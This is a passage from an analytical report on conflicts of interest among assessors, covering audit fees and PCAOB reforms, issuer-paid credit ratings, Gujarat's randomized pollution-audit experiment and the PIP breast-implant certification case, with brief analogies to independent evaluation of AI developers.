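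In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam examined auditors' decisions directly. An auditor must warn investors if there is substantial doubt that a company will survive another year. Clients want to avoid these warnings, so a compromised auditor might withhold them. The researchers studied roughly 1,150 financially distressed companies and controlled for differences such as size and bankruptcy risk. They found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were no less likely to receive a first warning.

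*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), by William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, came closest to testing the ban itself. It used detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit, both of which Congress had since banned. Corrections were more common among companies that paid more for unspecified other services and less common among those that paid more for tax services.

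These results make it difficult to argue that other fees corrupt the average audit. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because a single failure like Enron would barely move an average across thousands of companies. David Larcker and Scott Richardson found in 2004 that a higher share of other fees went with larger accruals in only about 8.5% of their sample, and the companies in that group tended to have weaker governance. Most studies also measured fees the auditor had already earned, while Andersen's partners were looking ahead to $100 million a year. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne tested that kind of incentive in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014). They found signs that, before the Act, audits were weaker among some clients that bought more of their auditor's other services the following year.

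Companies also choose which services to buy from their auditors. A well-run company might buy tax advice from its auditor and keep accurate books without either causing the other. Researchers have had few chances to study the banned services at American listed companies since 2002, because auditors no longer sell them to audit clients.

### What an adviser learns

Accountants who oppose wider bans say doing other work for a client makes auditors better at finding errors. Someone who prepares a company's tax return learns which transactions are unusual and where managers have made aggressive estimates. The audit team can use this knowledge without paying to acquire it again, which should make the audit cheaper or more thorough. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. The tax result in Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz is consistent with it and is one reason to treat tax advice differently from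 work such as building the accounting system.

On this view, separation has a drawback, because the auditor must also be careful about sharing what it learns with the client. Like an ISO certifier, an auditor can point out a weakness but may have to leave the repair to someone else.

The argument is about finding faults, but Andersen's main problem at Enron seems to have been failing to act on the ones it found. Its partners knew about Fastow's conflicts, and Bass had objected to some of the accounting. In August 2001, the Enron executive Sherron Watkins also took her concerns to Andersen, as Fox News notes. If Andersen's account of Chewco is right, years of close work with Enron still did not get it the one document it needed. Approval by an informed audit committee seems reasonable for services where the spillover is large and the auditor will not be checking its own work. The case for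 banning auditors from selling system design and internal audit to audit clients rests more on the reasoning that they should not review their own work, and on what investors would think, than on measured harm.

### The oversight board in 2026

The PCAOB is independent of the firms it inspects but depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. The board cut its budget from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The SEC cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval in November (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

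The SEC also replaced most of the board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The Act allows a former accountant to chair the board, but only after at least five years out of practice, compared with the one-year gap it requires of auditors who join a client.

In June 2026, the board proposed loosening a quality-control standard due to take effect on 15 December. The standard would require firms with more than 100 listed clients to bring in an outsider to help oversee their quality control. The board wants to drop this requirement as too costly, or perhaps keep it only for firms with more than 500 such clients, according to *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends auditors. In July, the board narrowed the circumstances in which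 its staff will recommend naming the client when it settles a case against an auditor. That makes it harder for investors to learn whose accounts a disciplined firm had checked.

In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its office for investors' interests. But it has since created five specialist enforcement units, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Christina Ho, a former board member, wants Congress to move all the board's powers to the SEC. She argues that inspectors concentrate on paperwork and have found more deficiencies in audits even as companies have had to correct their accounts less often.

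The SEC is reviewing the independence rules too. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, plans to update the staff's guidance first, then work with the board on its older rules, and possibly revise the SEC's own rules. Any proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest, according to *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association. Hohl denies that the aim is to weaken the rules, but he has repeated one company's complaint that they leave it no choice of auditor (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). A multinational may need one of the four largest firms as its auditor, and if it buys services from three of them that an auditor may not provide to the company it audits, only the fourth can audit it. Either relaxing the ban or buying those services from other firms would solve this.

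A separate SEC proposal would reduce what auditors check. Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on the companies' controls over financial reporting. The SEC would raise the main size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) explains that most listed companies would then be exempt, though their managers would still have to report on the controls.

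### New owners and new assessors

Private equity funds have been buying into American accounting firms since 2021. State laws generally require certified accountants to own a majority of any firm that signs audits, so the accountants keep a small audit firm and the fund invests in a separate company. That company owns the tax and consulting businesses and supplies the audit firm with staff, offices and technology. Grant Thornton's American firm and Baker Tilly both made such deals in 2024.

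The fund can pay for new technology that partners might not want to finance from their own profits. It also usually wants to sell its stake at a profit within several years, and the consulting side will often grow faster than the audit side. The audit firm relies on the consulting company for almost everything it needs to operate. The fund may own dozens of other businesses, any of which could be an audit client or sell to one. Independence rules can treat the two companies as one firm for some purposes, but someone must keep track of these ties as the fund buys and sells businesses.

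Gibson Dunn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the PCAOB in May 2026 to examine how private equity ownership affects auditor independence. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, is considering its own rules. Like the case of the certifier whose parent company sells consultancy, private equity ownership raises the question of how far up the chain of ownership a ban should reach.

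IESBA is extending accountants' independence rules to people who are not accountants. Companies increasingly publish figures such as carbon emissions, and engineers and certification bodies compete with audit firms to check them. IESBA's new standards apply to anyone who does this work within their scope, for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Rules for checking information from a company's suppliers and customers take effect in July 2028. If the client is a listed company or another company of public interest, the assessor may not sell it a service that might lead the assessor to review its own work. IESBA cannot impose the standards itself, so engineers and certifiers will have to follow them only where a regulator, a contract or another assurance standard requires it.

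## Who chooses and pays the assessor: credit ratings and pollution audits in Gujarat

The American and European reforms limit what else an auditor may sell to a client, but the client still pays for the audit. In credit ratings and pollution audits, the payer has changed, so researchers could compare verdicts under both arrangements. In 1974, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P), which had earned its money from investors, began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. In 2009, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat began an experiment with the opposite change, stopping about half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

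### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay. AAA is the top grade. According to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023), ratings of corporate securities began in 1909, when John Moody published a book grading most listed railroad bonds. Investors bought the ratings, so the agencies had good reason to warn them about weak bonds.

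Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell bonds, for ratings in 1970. Economists often cite the photocopier as a reason, because it let investors copy rating manuals instead of buying them. Issuers also became more willing to pay for ratings after the railroad company Penn Central defaulted that year and frightened lenders. Charging issuers lets an agency publish its ratings to everyone instead of only to subscribers, but it also makes the agency depend on the companies it rates.

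S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy could not easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

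The study covered corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in larger fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, and for bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern suggests that the conflict of interest contributed to the increase. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, or issuers might have given it better information once they became customers. But better information would probably have lowered some ratings, and it would not obviously have favoured the bonds with the largest fees. The study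 covers only one agency and one switch, so something else that changed at S&P in 1974 could also have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Shopping for a rating

An issuer that pays for its rating can usually also choose the agency. It can ask several agencies how they would rate a planned bond, hire the most generous one and keep the other opinions private. This practice, called rating shopping, can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

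Suppose three agencies rate a bond independently, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of one notch, the smallest step on the rating scale. If the issuer publishes only the most favourable rating, it will be about 0.85 notches too high on average, even if every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed this kind of argument in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). They showed that the problem is worse for complicated securities, because honest raters disagree more about them. An AI developer that could get informal opinions from several evaluators before commissioning a public report would have the same advantage as the issuer.

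Ratings shopping also puts pressure on the agencies, since a strict one may lose the whole fee. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front. An agency could then be strict about one deal and still keep the fee, but it could lose the next deal.

### Helping banks reach AAA

The conflict was stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which investment banks sold in large numbers before the 2008 financial crisis. To make one, a bank pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, protecting the tranches above it. Investors accepted the lowest interest on the AAA tranche, so the bank generally wanted that tranche to be as large as possible.

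Rating agencies used computer models to work out how large a CDO's AAA tranche could be, and they shared much of their method with the banks. A bank could run a proposed pool of loans through a model and swap some of them if the AAA tranche was too small. Agency analysts also told banks how a draft structure would fare. A company selling an ordinary bond can do little to change its finances before the rating, but a bank could rebuild a CDO until the AAA tranche was large enough. This created a self-review threat, because the agency was rating a product that its own feedback had helped to shape.

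Rating agencies could also depart from their models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 CDOs and compared the AAA tranche that a leading agency's main model supported with the one the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger one. It made bigger adjustments when the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and the CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

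If analysts had sound reasons to overrule the model, such as a skilled manager running the pool, the adjusted CDOs should not have done worse. The study cannot show how an agency paid by investors would have behaved. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, which Duflo and colleagues cite, comes closer to isolating the commercial pressure by comparing two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

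*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson, found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches rated AAA by only one of them. If shopping were the whole problem, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. Agencies also made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The banks apparently did not need to search for a generous agency, because the agencies were already matching each other.

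In 2009, the SEC barred rating agencies from rating a security if they had recommended how to structure it. They could still tell an issuer how a proposed structure would score. ISO makes a similar distinction for certifiers, but in structured finance a bank can learn almost as much from repeated scores as from advice.

### The plan to assign raters

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill that would have stopped issuers of structured securities, such as CDOs, from choosing the agency that gave each security its first rating. The amendment, from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, would have given that choice to a board under the SEC, with a majority of members from the investment industry. The board could have used a lottery or a formula that gave more work to accurate agencies, but it could not have followed the issuer's preference.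 The issuer would still have paid for the rating, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the plan with a requirement that the SEC study it. Under the final Act, the SEC then had to set up the Senate's system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. In December 2012, the SEC's staff set out arguments on both sides and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not go on to adopt an assignment system.

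Critics argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve. They also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved, while another part of Dodd-Frank required regulators to rely less on ratings. The board would also have needed to judge accuracy, which is difficult because a bond may take ten years to default and a recession can make every agency look bad at once.

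The formula for rewarding accuracy was meant to answer the first criticism, but it made the difficulty of measuring accuracy matter more. A lottery avoids that difficulty but gives a careless agency as much work as a careful one. Issuers could also have undermined the plan by advertising a second, more favourable rating, although investors could at least have compared it with the first.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) acknowledges the potential conflict but defends the existing issuer-paid model, arguing that it gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It cites ten-year default rates, which were lower for securities with higher ratings, even among the mortgage securities and CDOs at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order. But the order could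 be right even if every grade was too high, and an investor who bought AAA securities expecting almost no defaults would still have lost money.

Charging investors for ratings can also create a conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Regulators often make institutions hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor may want a lenient rating for a risky, high-yield bond, just as the issuer does.

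An agency's owners can matter too. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. A board that assigned raters at random would sometimes have assigned Moody's to those companies, so it would also have needed rules about ownership.

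### Audits that cost less than the tests

Researchers could only compare credit ratings retrospectively, but in Gujarat they could change how auditors were chosen and paid. The state's High Court created India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996. Each year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

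The system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified members and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

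Few people trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the required samples.

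The three-year limit shows a weakness of compulsory rotation. An audit firm that must give up one client still has to win the next, so if plants want lenient auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable however often auditors rotate.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system made four changes:

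- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to use the auditor it was given.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the tests and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
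- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit a sample of plants under the old rules to check how accurate the ordinary audits were. These visits did not affect anyone's pay, and the regulator did not see the results.

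### What the auditors reported

The ordinary audits were very inaccurate. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks put only 19% in that range. Honest measurements are unlikely to cluster just below the limit when backchecks at the same plants do not. Some auditors seem to have picked readings that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

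Across all the pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings at these plants were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The researchers use this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. Under the new system, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system placed 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

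Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules than at the plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. Higher income alone is also unlikely to have made the firms more honest, since they could have spent the extra money on better audits at all their plants.

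About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, puts the overall fall in emissions at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

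That average reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from accurate reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the measured effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

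The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they described these figures as far from definitive.

### Four changes at once

The experiment tested the changes together against the old system. No group of plants had random assignment without backchecks, or central payment without random assignment, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

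DeAngelo's trade-off helps to explain how the reforms could work together. Under the old system, an auditor who reported a violation might lose that plant's business and deter other plants from hiring them. Random assignment and central payment removed most of this loss, and backchecks made false reports more likely to be detected. Paying auditors for accuracy made honest work more profitable.

Each change would probably have worked less well alone. Without backchecks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and still invented readings. A plant could have secretly paid a randomly assigned auditor for a good report. Backchecks would have helped less if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still have got work. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take the samples.

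Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When that incentive began, their reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that backchecks mattered, because auditors became more accurate at their client plants under the old rules after one of those plants was backchecked.

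A reform that copied only the central fund would therefore rely on a part of the package that has not been tested on its own. The same is true of the pooled funds that some people have proposed for AI assessment.

### Readings and judgements

A pollution reading is unusually easy to check because a second team can visit the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its result with a legal limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but a pattern of mismatches across hundreds of readings is hard to attribute to this variation.

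A single default does not prove a credit rating wrong, since even good bonds sometimes fail. It is even harder to check an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair or an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. A second assessor may disagree because the first was biased or because the question is difficult. If assessors' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might learn to give the answer they expected their colleagues to give.

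Some parts of these jobs can be rechecked much as a pollution reading can. A second team could recount a company's stock or rerun an AI test on the same model with the same settings, but it could not as easily check whether the first team had chosen the right tests. Backchecks may therefore help keep the factual parts of an assessment accurate while leaving room for bias in the conclusion. The CDO ratings were open to such bias because analysts could overrule the model.

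An auditor who reports a reading without taking a sample knows that the number is invented. The trial provides evidence mostly about this kind of deliberate dishonesty, and much less about the unconscious bias that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described.

Assigning auditors may also cost more in other fields. An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, while a new financial auditor may need months to understand a large company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign financial auditors for longer than a year. That would preserve the auditor's expertise but allow more time to become friendly with the client.

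The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to show that independent auditors would do better than auditors chosen and paid by the plants. He thought this was obvious and called the old system a straw man. He also pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for smaller projects such as school buildings. But clients also choose and pay their assessors in accountancy, credit ratings and ISO certification, so the old system was not an unusual comparison. The trial also measured how much the auditors improved and showed that the plants responded, which nobody could have known in advance.

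His criticism is stronger as a warning about the size of the effect. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying readings on a large scale, so there was much to improve. The rise in S&P's ratings after 1974 was much smaller, a fifth of a category. A well-supervised profession would probably gain less from random assignment than Gujarat did.

### From Gujarat to national rules

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. In 2015, the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, and a summary of the researchers' grant on Grantome says payment goes through a central system. These accounts do not mention backchecks or pay for accuracy, and the trial cannot show how well the scheme would work without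 them.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. The grant summary describes the improvements as costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up. Better information from auditors may be a cheaper way to find the worst polluters, if the regulator acts on it.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random. Rule 12 bars them from having financial interests in the projects they audit, and from auditing their own work or a project whose environmental impact assessment they prepared. But rule 3 lets auditors take on work assigned by a project's owner, and the rules do not specify how this fits with random assignment.

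The rules also leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. If plants pay auditors directly at negotiated prices, an assigned auditor could still offer a favourable report for a higher fee. The rules create an agency to monitor and discipline auditors, but do not require it to repeat a set share of their readings.

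On 18 March 2026, the ministry gave this job to the National Productivity Council, a government body, for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. When the council published that page, it had not yet released application forms for auditors. It also had to tell people to disregard draft guidelines it had posted online by mistake, according to its *Corrigendum*.

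Even accurate audits need a regulator that can act on them. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution control boards were vacant in 2025, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close plants or collect compensation. In August 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled that the boards themselves could demand damages for environmental harm.

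## Breast implants and the certifier that never saw the silicone

Unlike many of Gujarat's auditors, who must have known that their readings were false, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland apparently did not know that anything was wrong at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For more than seven years it certified PIP's quality system while PIP filled many of its implants with a silicone gel not approved for medical use. PIP chose and paid the certifier, and also deceived it.

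### How a private company clears a product for sale

In the 1980s, European lawmakers began to regulate products under what they called the New Approach. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that the law sets general safety requirements and European standards bodies write the technical details. The manufacturer puts a CE mark on the product to declare that it complies. It can do this alone for low-risk products, but for riskier ones it needs a notified body, which a member state has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies.

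A manufacturer may apply to any notified body designated for its kind of product, and the two sign a private contract. A certificate issued in one country lets the manufacturer sell throughout the EU, so a manufacturer that finds one body too strict can try another elsewhere, much as a bond issuer can shop for a rating.

PIP used the full quality assurance route under a 1993 directive on medical devices. The notified body approved the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product. For the riskiest devices, it also examined the design file. It then visited periodically to check whether the manufacturer was following its own procedures. The directive allowed the notified body to arrive unannounced and test products, but did not explicitly require it to do either.

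### What TÜV Rheinland checked

Jean-Claude Mas, a former life-insurance salesman, founded PIP in 1991 and made it the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013). TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its silicone implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified it on 15 March. The file named a gel from an American supplier, Nusil, but PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

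TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice every time, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested. When PIP's employees learned of an upcoming audit, they hid the unapproved gel. PIP also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records and gave the auditors a full set of documents describing the approved gel.

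PIP kept records of its real purchases of Nusil gel. These purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. Assuming an average of 300 grams of gel per implant, these would have needed about six tonnes. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The French court, drawing on the criminal investigation, found that PIP had not tampered with the Nusil records. If the court is right, an auditor could have discovered the problem without seeing any silicone, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made.

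### The inspection of March 2010

Surgeons had begun to report an unusual number of ruptures, and in 2009 the French medical products regulator received information about possible problems at PIP. Its inspectors went to the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the design file. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates and then withdrew them.

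More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews. AFP reported that PIP had put the industrial gel in 75% of its implants. Because it did so at random, a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant removed.

The medical harm is less clear than the fraud. Early studies suggested that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, and the French health ministry recommended removing them as a precaution. In 2014, however, a scientific panel appointed by the European Commission could not link the implants to toxicity and saw no need for precautionary removal, according to AFP's *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017). Thousands of women had the implants removed. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison. He died in 2019.

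### Schmitt and the duty to be alert

PIP had no money left, so women sued its insurer, clinics, surgeons, regulators and TÜV Rheinland. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

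The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it also held that they had a "duty to be alert", and that a notified body that had evidence a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

A German appeal court had held that certification existed to get products onto the market, not to protect patients. The EU court held instead that the notified body's work was meant to protect the people who use the device. Under its ruling, national law would determine whether a patient could claim damages when a notified body failed in its duties.

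### Opposite answers in Germany and France

The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. According to Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland could rely on the documents PIP gave it and had no duty to inspect the factory unannounced or check the implants' composition. In a later case, the court accepted that patients might in principle sue a notified body for negligence, depending on the facts. No patient succeeded against TÜV Rheinland in the German courts. The last claim there failed in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

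A commercial court in Toulon, France, held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court thought the auditors should have investigated further because they had stated that they checked PIP's raw-material records.

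Three appeal courts then ruled differently on TÜV Rheinland's liability in 2021. The Versailles court ruled for the company. The Aix-en-Provence court ruled against it in a separate case and allowed claims from 13,456 women, awarding each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, or about €40 million in total. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their papers did not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The Paris court also held the company liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

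In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case. It agreed that buying no approved gel in 2004 while making 20,000 implants was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But the Aix judges had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the November 2004 audit that should have caught it. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon.

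French courts have continued to hold the certifier responsible. In early 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In two further rulings in January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation confirmed that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026).

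Langenbucher attributes the split between the German and French courts to legal doctrine and culture, but the courts also worked from different facts. The German case proceeded on the basis that TÜV Rheinland had never looked at PIP's business records. French judges had evidence from the criminal investigation that auditors had checked the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009, so they could treat the missing gel as a warning that was available to the auditors.

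If a certifier must act only on the warning signs it finds, it has an incentive to examine few records, because it will then find few signs and may be safer from lawsuits than a more thorough rival. The Aix court tried to avoid this by holding that the directive itself required TÜV Rheinland to check where PIP's raw materials came from. The Cour de cassation relied more narrowly on the auditors' admission that they had looked at the purchasing records.

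### Deceived or captured?

PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, by hiding evidence, which is different from capture, where an assessor goes easy on a client to protect a fee or some other benefit. The courts have documented the deception in detail. The French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland, and a final ruling confirmed the certifier's status as a victim, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The civil courts ruled against TÜV Rheinland for carelessness, but did not find that it knew about the gel or kept quiet to keep a client. Andersen's partners, by contrast, knew about Fastow's conflicts of interest at Enron and kept the client anyway.

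TÜV Rheinland also has a reasonable defence to the charge of carelessness. EU law required it to assess PIP's procedures, and professional standards called for auditors to work from samples. The company told the French courts that comparing gel with implants was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to identify one gel among the many materials PIP bought, work out which products used it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that PIP's reported rupture rate had stayed near 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers, and had risen only in late 2009. Notified bodies did not receive those incident reports in any case.

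These arguments are strong against the complaint that TÜV Rheinland never cut open an implant. They are weaker for 2004, when PIP went a whole year without buying the main ingredient of a product in full production. Stock and cancelled orders can explain low purchases, but a year with none needed an explanation, and the auditors could have asked PIP's purchasing staff for one. This is easier to see with hindsight, since the auditors were not looking for missing gel.

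A conflict of interest could still have affected how hard TÜV Rheinland looked. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Most of the worry about conflicts concerns reporting, but they can also discourage discovery, which costs money and annoys clients. Because surprise visits were optional, a notified body that insisted on them risked losing manufacturers to competitors that announced theirs. TÜV Rheinland could have visited unannounced at any time, but it never did in the ten years that the German case covered.

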